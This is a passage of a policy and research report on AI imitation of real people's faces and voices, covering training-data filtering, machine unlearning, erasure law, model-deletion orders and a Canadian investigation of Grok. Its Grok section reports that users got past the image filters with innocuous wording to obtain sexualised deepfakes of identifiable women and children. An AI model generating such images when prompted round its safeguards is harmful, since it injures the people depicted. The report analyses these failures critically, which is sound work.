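In a second experiment, 300 other listeners judged whether each clip was real or artificial. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. The clones were convincing but not perfect. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They did not find that people judged cloned voices to be more human than real ones, an effect that earlier research had found for some AI-generated faces.

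A few seconds of speech are enough to imitate a voice, though longer clips help. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), prompts averaging only two seconds shorter reduced the similarity to the speaker's voice in both models. In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, Turetzky and Adi (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of outputs that four speech generators had produced from YouTube recordings. Some clips gave a much closer likeness than others, and they were largely the same clips for all four generators. The teacher's forty-minute interview therefore exposes her more than a voicemail greeting would.

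Imitation works less well for voices unlike those in the training data. Jia and colleagues trained their encoder only on North American accents and thought this limited the likeness on a mostly British test set. VALL-E's developers reported similar trouble with accents. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) uses one recording from each speaker with dysarthria, a disorder that impairs control of the muscles used in speech, to generate training data for speech recognisers. It leaves open whether cloning preserves the features of such speech or smooths them away. Leaving one person out of the training data made little difference in these systems, but people may have been harder to imitate when their whole group was missing.

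To test a face generator fairly, researchers need people whose pictures it has not learned from. *AnyPhoto* (2026) uses a benchmark of rarely photographed people who do not appear in the training data. It compares the generated face with a second real photo of the person, because a system could otherwise score well by copying the photo it was given. *MYSTIQUE* found that 70 of its 240 test cases involved people who closely resembled someone in its training data, so it also reports results without those cases. Face-Adapter, a method tested for comparison, scored about 0.50 with or without them, which suggests that the remaining cases were no harder. Verma and colleagues measured about the same top score for celebrities whom a model draws by name, although the two tests differ too much for a close comparison.

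*Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a system that fills in a hidden part of a face. On 960 images of 320 people, it preserved identity as well as a rival system fine-tuned on five photographs of each person. The test faces belonged to celebrities, however, so the underlying image model may have already learned some of them.

Average scores can hide how often an imitation fails, so *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) also measures the share of outputs whose similarity to the person exceeds a chosen threshold. A low share would be little comfort to the teacher, because a user can generate another picture in seconds and keep the best one.

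### When developers filter out a whole category

An objection removes one person's data, but some developers remove entire topics from their training data to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted ability. Experiments with this kind of filtering show when it works.

Filtering training data has worked well for specialised knowledge in text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and, in the strictest version, dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored around chance on questions about the removed material when they could not see a list of possible answers. They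 still resisted acquiring the knowledge after 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical words and fragments of words from the training data, rather than whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computing for a filtered model to match an unfiltered one on medical text, compared with about 30 times when whole documents were dropped.

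Filtering pictures has worked much less well. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two into abuse imagery even if it never trained on any. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this defence using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse imagery. They compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children. The best found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and asked people to judge the output.

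The filtered models produced the substitute less often, but twelve attempts at most were enough for a 95% chance of getting one. Filtering also made the children in these pictures look at least six years older on average. Further training of the filtered models removed most of the remaining protection. Creţu and colleagues concluded that filtering offers limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers and none for models anyone can download.

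A detector that misses 6% of pictures would also struggle to protect a famous person. If a film star appears in 10,000 training pictures, 600 would remain, more than the 364 that Verma and colleagues estimated a model needs to imitate a celebrity. Small remnants can matter in text too. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

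Incomplete filtering explains only part of the problem. To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of the descriptions they tried produced it. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, found something similar for painting. They trained an image generator on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out nearly all art, then trained a small adapter for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 of that artist's works. In a user study, 76% preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion, which had trained on many paintings and received only the artist's name. Their generator won only 31.5% of comparisons against a method that combined example pictures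 with Stable Diffusion's training on art. Broad training on art therefore helped, but a model could imitate a painter without it. Ren and colleagues warn that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles.

### Why filtering works for some abilities and not for others

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data suits precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, such as scientific facts, but not general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A model cannot work out the results of a laboratory experiment from novels and recipes, so it lacks that knowledge if the few relevant papers are removed.

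The link between a film star's name and her face is also precise knowledge, which a model can't get from other people's photographs. A developer who removes her pictures thoroughly enough therefore prevents users from generating her face by name. But a model can combine things it learned separately, such as children and glasses. Likewise, a face generator trained on many people can already draw noses, eyes and chins of most shapes, and needs only the teacher's portrait to show which ones are hers.

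The same weakness appeared in the biology experiment. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that someone who can find such a passage gains little from the model, because they could read it themselves. That reasoning does not apply to faces and voices. Someone who has the teacher's clip still needs a model to speak in her voice, so the model adds almost all of the danger to her.

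### How many people would have to object

Even if one objection cannot affect a model's general ability, a great many might. If each objector had thirty pictures in a dataset of 2.3 billion, removing 1% of the dataset would take about 770,000 people, and removing 10% would take about 7.7 million.

The closest evidence on the effect of such a loss comes from text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with 1.5 billion weights trained on a web dataset with and without the sites that had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge was 42.8 without them and 42.5 with them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% more of the text, the average was 42.6. They attribute the small change partly to other sites republishing the same articles.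 Losses appeared in narrower areas, such as medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the material, and in facts presented in tables and lists.

Image generators may tolerate far larger cuts in training data. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) describes models trained only on ImageNet, a research collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, less than a thousandth of the 2.3 billion images used for Stable Diffusion. On common benchmarks they matched or beat well-known generators, including FLUX-dev. The result is less informative about portraits, since ImageNet's labels name objects and animals rather than people. Ren and colleagues' art-free generator shows a drawback of small datasets. It trained on 9.11 million pictures, against roughly 600 million for the version of Stable Diffusion they compared it with. The two models performed similarly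 on photographs like those in the art-free model's training set, but on a different standard collection the art-free model's error score was nearly twice as high.

Nobody seems to have removed a growing share of people from a face or voice dataset and recorded when quality fell. Indirect evidence suggests that millions of objections would make little difference if the objectors resembled the people who stayed, but they might not. If most speakers of a regional accent opted out, a voice generator would probably become worse at that accent, even for those who stayed in the data. When Creţu and colleagues removed children from the training data, prompts for "woman" and "mother" also produced fewer young women, and one of the models had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

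At the extreme, a developer could leave everyone out of the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an image generator that Nichol and colleagues trained without pictures of people. Its developers could not get it to draw a person with any prompt they tried, harmful or harmless. Creţu and colleagues consider such a model far less general than any existing commercial or open one.

A company short of data could also pay people to provide it, since a model's general ability depends on having many varied examples, not on whose they are. The 2018 speaker encoder was trained on 36 million recordings from 18,000 speakers, very roughly 39,000 hours. Paying people to record that much would be expensive but possible, though nobody knows whether the resulting system would match those trained on millions of hours. If many people objected to the use of their data, voice cloning could therefore become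 more expensive to develop, and perhaps somewhat worse, but others could still clone the objectors' voices.

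## Erasure requests, model deletion and machine unlearning

Most people who find out that a company has trained on their data do so after the training has finished. The music teacher might find her school's website in a developer's list of sources and ask the company to erase her data. Deleting thirty photographs from a dataset is easy, but it is much less clear what the company must do about a model already trained on them.

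### Erasure and objection in the two laws

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase personal data on request in certain situations. The teacher could argue that the company had no legal ground for scraping her portrait, or that it no longer needs the file now that training is over. She could also object under Article 21, because a successful objection is a ground for erasure. The company must answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. While it considers whether its reasons outweigh hers, she can require it to store the data without using them. It can refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research, or if another exception applies, but it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the supervisory authority.

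India's right to erasure, in section 12 of the DPDP Act, does not cover scraped data. If the teacher lived in Pune, she could still use it against a photo app to which she had uploaded portraits and given consent for training. But the company may keep data it needs for the purpose she agreed to, and if it had described that purpose as "developing and improving our models", it would say it still needs her portraits.

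She could avoid that argument by withdrawing her consent. The company would then have to stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase them. But withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so the company could reply that the training was over before she withdrew. The Indian act does not give her a right to object.

### What a developer can do with a request

The simplest response is to delete her files and keep them out of future datasets. The developer then needs a list of the files' web addresses, because the next crawl will find the same pictures again.

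A developer that runs its own service can also refuse prompts that contain the teacher's name, or compare uploaded faces and generated pictures with a stored reference and block any match. Matching faces requires the developer to keep a record of her face after it has promised to erase it. She can consent to that, but the filter must also measure the faces of other people in uploaded pictures, who have not consented.

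The French authority, the CNIL, issued guidance in June 2025 that allows alternatives where a model's design makes individual erasure or objection difficult, according to Kirk and Stephenson in *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training*. Developers may, for example, filter names out of the output or document how they suppress certain results, as long as they record why they chose this approach.

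In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB mentions machine unlearning only as a longer-term addition to output filters, and only for special categories of data that a developer collected by accident. It says that if algorithms could one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", they might replace filters or retraining, which suggests that it does not think they can yet. The guidelines do not spell out what a developer must do to a model's weights when someone asks for an ordinary portrait to be erased.

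A developer may also refuse to change the model on the grounds that its weights contain no personal data, and so nothing of the teacher's to erase. If that is wrong, the developer must either retrain the model or find some other way to remove what the model learned from her data.

### What it means for a model to forget

*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) gives a common formal definition of successful unlearning. It compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten.

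Training involves chance, since the developer usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Take any property that a model might have. Let p be the probability that the altered model has it, and q the probability that a retrained model has it. The method counts as an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every such property,

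p ≤ e^ε × q + δ, and q ≤ e^ε × p + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, the probabilities are identical and the method is called exact. Otherwise it is approximate.

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and 1% of retrained models would by chance draw the teacher recognisably when someone types her name. The altered model may then do so with a probability of at most about 1.2%. The guarantee limits every other property in the same way, including ones nobody has thought to test.

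### Exact unlearning by splitting the data

Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition, but a developer can't repeat months of computing for every erasure request. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed an exact method that needs less computation, called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into shards that do not overlap and trains a separate model on each. The models classify new inputs by voting. When a person asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained her data. Each shard is divided into slices, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last version saved before her data were added.

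With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on only one shard, a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Sixty requests spread at random will affect about 19 shards, and several hundred will affect practically all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three requests per shard.

In their experiments, splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made retraining 4.63 times faster for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures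 reduced that loss to about two points.

Each of those requests concerned a single item, but the teacher has thirty photographs. If they were scattered at random over 20 shards, they would fall into about 16 of them, and the developer would have to retrain most of the system to meet her request alone. The developer could avoid this by putting all the pictures of each person into one shard, but it would first have to sort the whole dataset by face, which would mean processing biometric data about everyone in it. Sorting by website would be less intrusive and would work for her school's pages, but not for copies elsewhere.

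The method also suits classifiers better than generators. Twenty classifiers can decide by majority vote whether a picture shows a cat, but there is no obvious way to take a majority of twenty generated pictures. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper by 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, add that a developer must plan for such methods before training, because nobody can apply them afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way.

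Exact unlearning of a large generator therefore mostly means waiting for the developer to train its next model. Developers replace their models often, and each time they can leave out the data of everyone who has objected since the last one. Until then the old model stays in use, and if the developer has published the weights, people can go on using it indefinitely.

### Approximate unlearning and how researchers test it

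Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights. One approach runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, so that the model gets worse at reproducing them. Another continues training on everything else, in the hope that the model will lose what it learned from the data to be forgotten. Many newer methods train the model to give a substitute response, such as drawing an unnamed woman when a prompt contains the name of a particular film star.

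Nobody can check directly whether such a method meets the formal definition on a large model because, as Marino and colleagues explain, measuring how close the two sets of probabilities are is computationally infeasible. Researchers instead use indirect tests. They check whether the model still produces the forgotten material, whether it still does everything else well, and whether they can tell from its behaviour that a given file was in the training set.

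*Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to make an image generator forget a celebrity and test whether it can still draw other people. The researchers generate 64 pictures of the celebrity, edit each one to match the same prompt with "a man" or "a woman" in place of the name, and use the original and edited pictures as training pairs. They then generate 64 pictures of each of four other film stars and check whether a classifier still recognises them. Four film stars are a small sample of the people a model can draw, and the test cannot detect damage to the likeness of anyone the classifier doesn't know.

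A method can do well on such tests and still fall well short of the definition. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) concludes that existing methods are inconsistent with the original meaning of unlearning. A model can stop producing something but still retain it, as *UNO* (2025) points out, and suppressed material can return. Forgetting too thoroughly is also a risk. If a model is conspicuously worse at one person's face than at any stranger's, the difference reveals that she was in the training data. Marino and colleagues note that researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made it famous.

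The teacher also has to take the company's word for all of this. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes the person who asks for deletion, the company that carries it out and an auditor who checks the result. The auditor can either test how the model responds to chosen inputs or examine its weights. The person requesting deletion can act as her own auditor, but if the model runs on the company's servers, she can only try prompts.

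*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods on language models against four requirements: that the model forget the data, that it keep its other abilities, that outsiders cannot tell who was in the training data, and that the person who requested deletion can verify it. No method met all four. The last two conflict, because a signal that proves to the requester that their data was removed also reveals to anyone else who can read it that the data was once there. The paper proposes building the signal into the model so that only someone with internal access can see it. The requester would then need an auditor to whom the company grants that access.

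### Making a model forget a voice or a face

Generators that work from a sample present a different problem because they can imitate people they never trained on. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) defined forgetting a speaker as no longer copying that person's voice, even when a user supplies a recording of it. They trained VoiceBox, a speech generator, on 50,000 hours of English speech and chose ten speakers for it to forget.

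Their method works because VoiceBox generates speech in a random voice when it receives text without a voice sample. The researchers gave the original model only a text, then trained a copy to produce the same speech when it received that text with a clip of a speaker it was meant to forget. They also continued ordinary training on other speakers so that the copy would not lose its skill. They call the method Teacher-Guided Unlearning because engineers use "teacher" for a model that another model learns from. The substitute voice changes each time, so it gives no consistent clue to the original.

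Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (*PIU*, 2026) trained Arc2Face, which generates images of a person from an embedding of their face, to respond to the forgotten person's embedding by drawing someone else from the dataset with a moderately different face. They changed only 4.29% of the weights and repeated the experiment separately for 50 people. Shi, Zhang and Yang (*IREU*, 2026) left the image generator unchanged and retrained the encoder that turns an uploaded portrait into numbers. They needed only one photograph of the person to be forgotten.

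The table shows how closely the output resembled the person in the sample, where 1 is a perfect match. The studies used different recognition networks, so voice scores cannot be compared with face scores.

| Experiment | Forgotten person, before | Forgotten person, after | Other people, before | Other people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: retrained from scratch without the ten speakers | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
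| Same study: Teacher-Guided Unlearning of the ten speakers | 0.708 | 0.169 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| Same study: Teacher-Guided Unlearning of a speaker who was never in the training data | 0.678 | 0.186 | 0.649 | 0.630 |
| Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues: one face at a time | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Shi and colleagues: the photograph used for unlearning | – | 0.01 | – | 0.55 |
| Same study: other photographs of the same person | – | 0.15 | – | 0.55 |

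The voice results are strong. A similarity score of 0.169 is about what recordings of two different people get, and listeners' average rating of the likeness fell from 4.44 to 1.28. Simpler methods did much worse. Reversing the training left a similarity of 0.402 for the forgotten speakers and lowered it from 0.649 to 0.437 for everyone else. Another method reached 0.179, but a speech recogniser got 47% of the words in the generated speech wrong, because the model had learned to produce noise for the forgotten speakers.

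The face results are more mixed. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues reduced the likeness to 0.31, which is still higher than the 0.2 or so between the forgotten person and the substitute. Their method also gives users a face that leans towards that of another real person, who has not asked for this. An older method they tested reached nearly the same score for the forgotten person but cut the score for others to 0.44. Shi and colleagues report lower scores, although the likeness was greater for photographs the encoder had not seen during unlearning. They also asked 54 people whether pictures generated before and after unlearning showed the same person, and the answer was yes for about 7% of the pairs.

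These experiments are small compared with what a company would face. Kim and colleagues removed ten speakers at once, with no more damage to other voices than when they removed one, and Shi and colleagues removed five faces. These results don't show how well a model would work after a hundred thousand removals. Kim and colleagues also had about 15 minutes of training audio for each removed speaker. The teacher's interview is long enough, but someone whose voice is online only in a short clip would have to record more and give it to the company.

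Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, avoid retraining. Their method, TruS, steers the model's internal activity during speech generation away from the features that identify an opted-out speaker, without altering emotion or rhythm. It works for speakers inside and outside the training data. Lee and colleagues accurately describe this as a change from "data deletion to inference-time control", since TruS removes nothing from the weights. The protection works only if whoever runs the model also runs TruS.

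### Why forgetting someone does not prevent imitation

The first row of the table matters most for the law. Kim and colleagues retrained their model from scratch without the ten speakers, which is exact unlearning and satisfies the formal definition. The model still imitated them almost as well as before, scoring 0.687 instead of 0.708. It had learned how to copy voices from thousands of other people, so it needed only a short clip of a speaker to imitate them.

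The definition requires this result. Suppose a retrained model would copy the teacher's voice from an uploaded clip with a probability of 95%. With the same ε and δ as before, the altered model must do so with a probability of at least 94%. A model that does not imitate her behaves very differently from one that was never trained on her voice, so it fails the test. By that standard, Teacher-Guided Unlearning is a poor unlearning method, although it does what she would want.

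Forgetting a person and preventing imitation of her are therefore separate goals, and pursuing one can set back the other. A company forgets the teacher by removing the data it has from her. To block imitation of her voice, it has to obtain a sample, keep some trace of it in the model or in a filter, and recognise her whenever she appears, even if it had never held any data about her.

Article 17 fits the first goal. It gives her a claim to have her data erased, but a model that holds none of her data has nothing to erase, however well it copies her. An objection under Article 21 may cover more. When a user uploads a clip of her, the service processes her data, and if it relies on legitimate interest, she can object to that as well. If her objection succeeds, the service has to recognise later clips of her to respect it, which would require something like the methods that Kim and Lee and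 their colleagues propose.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing the effect of training data from suppressing content in outputs, and warn that people often confuse the two. A developer can remove a person's data and still get outputs that resemble her, or suppress those outputs while the data remain in the weights. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training set includes people's own snapshots of him.

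They also doubt that anyone can say precisely what to remove. If a woman asks a developer to delete pictures of her, it has to decide whether that includes family photographs with other people in them, or street scenes where she is in the background. They think the right remedy depends on her complaint. If a company trained on her data without a legal ground, suppressing outputs may not address her complaint, which is about the training. If she fears imitation, removing the data does not help her. They expect no great technical improvement soon, and advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts and not to expect perfect results. The CNIL's guidance is already close to that position.

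Marino and colleagues agree that the gaps exist, but they want researchers and lawmakers to close them rather than give up on unlearning. They list six ways unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, such as correcting errors from mislabelled data or resisting attempts to extract confidential information. They argue that some of these uses do not need the strict guarantee, since a company that wants to improve accuracy, for example, can measure it. This answers only part of the criticism, because they leave the GDPR aside and do not count output filters as unlearning.

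The voice experiments are a better reply to Bogen and colleagues, at least on suppression. Much of their pessimism is based on targets that no program can define, such as a drawing too similar to Spiderman or the knowledge needed to make a poison. A voice is easier to define, because a network can score how closely an output matches it. But it is still hard to draw boundaries between people who sound alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could deprive others with similar voices of a useful service. For example, an objection from a stranger who sounds like him could prevent a man who has lost his speech from getting a synthetic version of his old voice.

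### Orders to destroy a model

Bogen and colleagues think that deleting an entire model because one person asked for erasure would probably stretch Article 17 too far, since the model also depends on the data of thousands or millions of others. An authority has a stronger case for ordering deletion if it finds that a company obtained a whole dataset unlawfully. American lawyers call an order to give up the resulting model algorithmic disgorgement.

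The best-known case involves Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. From 2017 to 2019 it extracted millions of face images from users' photographs, combined them with public datasets and used the results to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of misleading users about the app's face recognition and of keeping photographs after people had deactivated their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and every model or algorithm it had developed using users' photographs.

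Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. That gave it a strong reason to comply, but outsiders cannot tell from such a statement whether every copy was deleted, or which models the company counted as derived from the data. The company, by then called Paravision, said that the face recognition model it had released in September 2020 used no data from Ever's users. If that is right, it lost its older models under the order but could keep its current product.

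The FTC has since applied this remedy to face data. In 2023 it required Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete videos and face embeddings obtained before 2018 and anything Ring had derived from them. That December it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the pictures and the algorithms it had built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same. Another 2023 settlement concerned children's voice recordings that Amazon had kept from its Alexa speakers. The order prohibits Amazon from training on recordings that users have asked it to delete.

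In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a model built with personal data. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their valid consent. Alipay used the data to build a model for Apple that scored how likely customers were to have enough money in their accounts. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple. Because the model belonged to a foreign company, the commission probably has to rely heavily on what Alipay reports about its destruction.

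In May 2025, the High Court in Nairobi required closer supervision of a deletion, though of data and not of a model. It gave the company behind World, a project that scans people's irises and faces to issue digital identities, seven days to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, and it put Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner in charge of overseeing the deletion. Watching a company erase its servers gives an official better evidence than receiving a letter, but neither can rule out a copy somewhere else.

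These orders also differ in how much capability they remove. Alipay's model depended on the payment records of 40 million people, which Alipay could not lawfully replace, so losing the model probably meant losing the ability to produce the score. A company ordered to destroy a voice generator could train a new one on recordings it had paid for, and the new model could still copy the voices of the people whose complaints led to the order.

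## Orders against services that generate images and voices of real people

If a company trained its voice generator only on recordings it paid for, the music teacher cannot complain about the training, because it used none of her data. But when a user uploads a clip of her, the company receives her voice, measures it and produces speech from it, and data protection law applies to all three steps.

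### The uploaded portrait and the false picture

Suppose someone copies the teacher's portrait from her school's website, uploads it to an image service and asks for a picture of her drunk at a party. The service stores the file, an encoder turns her face into numbers, a generator produces the picture, and the service stores the result and sends it back. Under the GDPR, every step that involves data relating to her is processing of personal data.

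The portrait clearly relates to the teacher, and so does the picture of her at a party that never took place. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote in 2007 that information need not be true to count as personal data. The GDPR also gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about them, which would be pointless if false data fell outside the law. Correction doesn't suit a fake picture, since there was no real party to show accurately. Erasure fits better, and the teacher can demand it if the service had no legal ground for making the picture.

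A false picture can fall under the stricter rules for special categories of personal data. In its 2023 judgment on Meta, the Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct. A generated picture that appears to show the teacher having sex would probably count as data about her sex life, so the service would need her explicit consent to make it. A generated nude is a harder case, because nakedness alone reveals little about a person's sex life.

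### Whether the provider is responsible for the picture

The provider's natural defence, as in India, is that the user decided everything and the company only handled data on his behalf.

This defence has some merit if a business customer builds its own app on a developer's model and sets the rules. It is much weaker for a consumer service, where the company decides which requests to accept, what its filters block, how long it keeps uploads and whether it uses them to improve its products, and earns money from the service. The GDPR also allows for joint controllers, so the user and the company can both be responsible.

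In *Russmedia*, a judgment of December 2025, the Court of Justice held that a Romanian classified-ads site was a controller of the personal data in a false advertisement that a user had posted about a woman. An image service contributes more than that site did, because it makes the picture. But the site published the advertisement, while many image services only return a file to the person who asked for it, so the judgment does not settle whether those services are controllers.

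A user who keeps the picture to himself may be exempt because his purpose is purely personal, but the exemption does not extend to the company. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the law still applies to controllers that provide the means for such personal activities.

If the provider is a controller, it needs a legal ground for handling the teacher's face, and it usually cannot ask for her consent. It could rely on legitimate interest when a colleague puts her on a birthday card, but not when he asks for a picture of her undressed, since her interests would plainly outweigh the company's. The provider therefore has to build a service that handles the first request and refuses the second. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, considering the risks, the cost and what is technically possible. This duty applies however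 the model was trained, even if it learned only from paid volunteers.

### How Grok came to undress people in public

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, has applied this kind of reasoning to Grok in detail. The findings are in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is the federal privacy law for businesses. Dufresne investigated both X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which develops Grok.

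People could use Grok's image tools through a chatbot inside X, through xAI's app and website, or by tagging @Grok in a thread on X. Results from the chatbot and the app stayed private unless the user shared a link. When someone tagged @Grok in a public thread, everyone could see the image there.

The companies added the tools in stages. In August 2024, Grok on X began generating images with another company's model. In December 2024, xAI replaced that model with its own, Aurora, which it also offered in the standalone app. The @Grok account started generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July 2025, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face unchanged while altering the rest of the picture. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took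 the user to Grok's website, where they could change the picture and then post the result on X.

Within days, users were getting past the filters with innocuous wording and asking @Grok for sexualised pictures of identifiable women and children. The companies told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January 2026, xAI stopped the @Grok account from answering such requests and limited its image generation to paying X subscribers. It extended the block on such requests to the chatbot and the standalone app on 14 January. Dufresne opened his investigation the next day.

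Nobody knows how many pictures Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated about 3 million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million and the rate at more than 6,000 an hour. AI Forensics, another non-profit, analysed over 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal attire, and about 2% showed people who appeared 18 or younger. These counts measure different things, since someone in minimal attire may have consented or may not exist. Dufresne took no position on the number and found only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

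The companies' own numbers were much less informative. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts based on reports from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to estimate how many such images its standalone app had produced.

### Who needed whose consent

PIPEDA has no equivalent of legitimate interest, and companies generally need consent to collect, use or disclose personal information. X Corp. and xAI admitted that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures. They argued that they did not need one because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". They said the person who typed the request collected and used the information for personal and artistic purposes, which the act does not regulate.

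Dufresne rejected this based on the companies' own conduct. Their privacy policies state that they collect users' posts, uploads and prompts, and xAI's policy also covers Grok's answers. The companies developed and hosted the tool and offered it to users as part of a business. Users supplied the pictures and requests, but the companies collected them and made the processing possible, so they had to ensure that the people depicted had consented.

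The argument is convincing, but it also applies to any online photo editor, which collects uploads and makes the edits possible. Few people would expect an editor to contact everyone in a holiday picture before brightening the sky. The Canadian rules on the form of consent limit the consequences, because they generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people would not reasonably expect the use, or if it creates a meaningful risk of significant harm. Sexualised deepfakes meet all three conditions. Dufresne noted that people post photographs for unrelated reasons, such as sharing a holiday with friends, and that someone else may have posted them. Brightening a sky meets none of the conditions, so implied consent might be enough.

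He also found that the generated images were themselves personal information. A deepfake appears to be about a specific individual, which is enough even if the body in the picture is not a real person's. European law points to the same conclusion. The finding affects what the companies owed people, because if only the uploaded photograph were personal information, they could have argued that everything objectionable in the picture was the model's invention and outside the act.

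Dufresne accepted that checking consent might be difficult or even impractical on a large social network. In his view, this did not reduce the obligation, because the companies had created the difficulty through how they built and released the tool.

### A service "capable of" producing such images

Section 5(3) of PIPEDA allows companies to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even with consent. Dufresne asked whether an image generation service that is "capable of producing explicit, sexualized deepfakes" met this standard, which on its face is a question about what the service can do.

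Read literally, the question would condemn almost every good image editor. A model that can keep a face and change the clothes around it has most of what it needs to remove them. The experiments with filtered training data suggest why this is hard to avoid, since models combine things that they learned separately. But Dufresne did not go that far. He applied four factors from a Federal Court case, *Turner v. Telus*:

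- **Sensitivity.** Sexualised deepfakes contain sensitive information about the people in them, and young people's information is particularly sensitive.
- **Business need.** Offering an image generator is a legitimate interest for both companies. The interest does not extend to a generator that allows non-consensual sexualised pictures of identifiable people.
- **Less invasive means.** The companies could have built strong safeguards before launch, at comparable cost, and still offered an image editor.
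- **Proportionality.** The harm and the loss of privacy significantly outweighed the benefits, because the companies did not check consent and their safeguards did not work.

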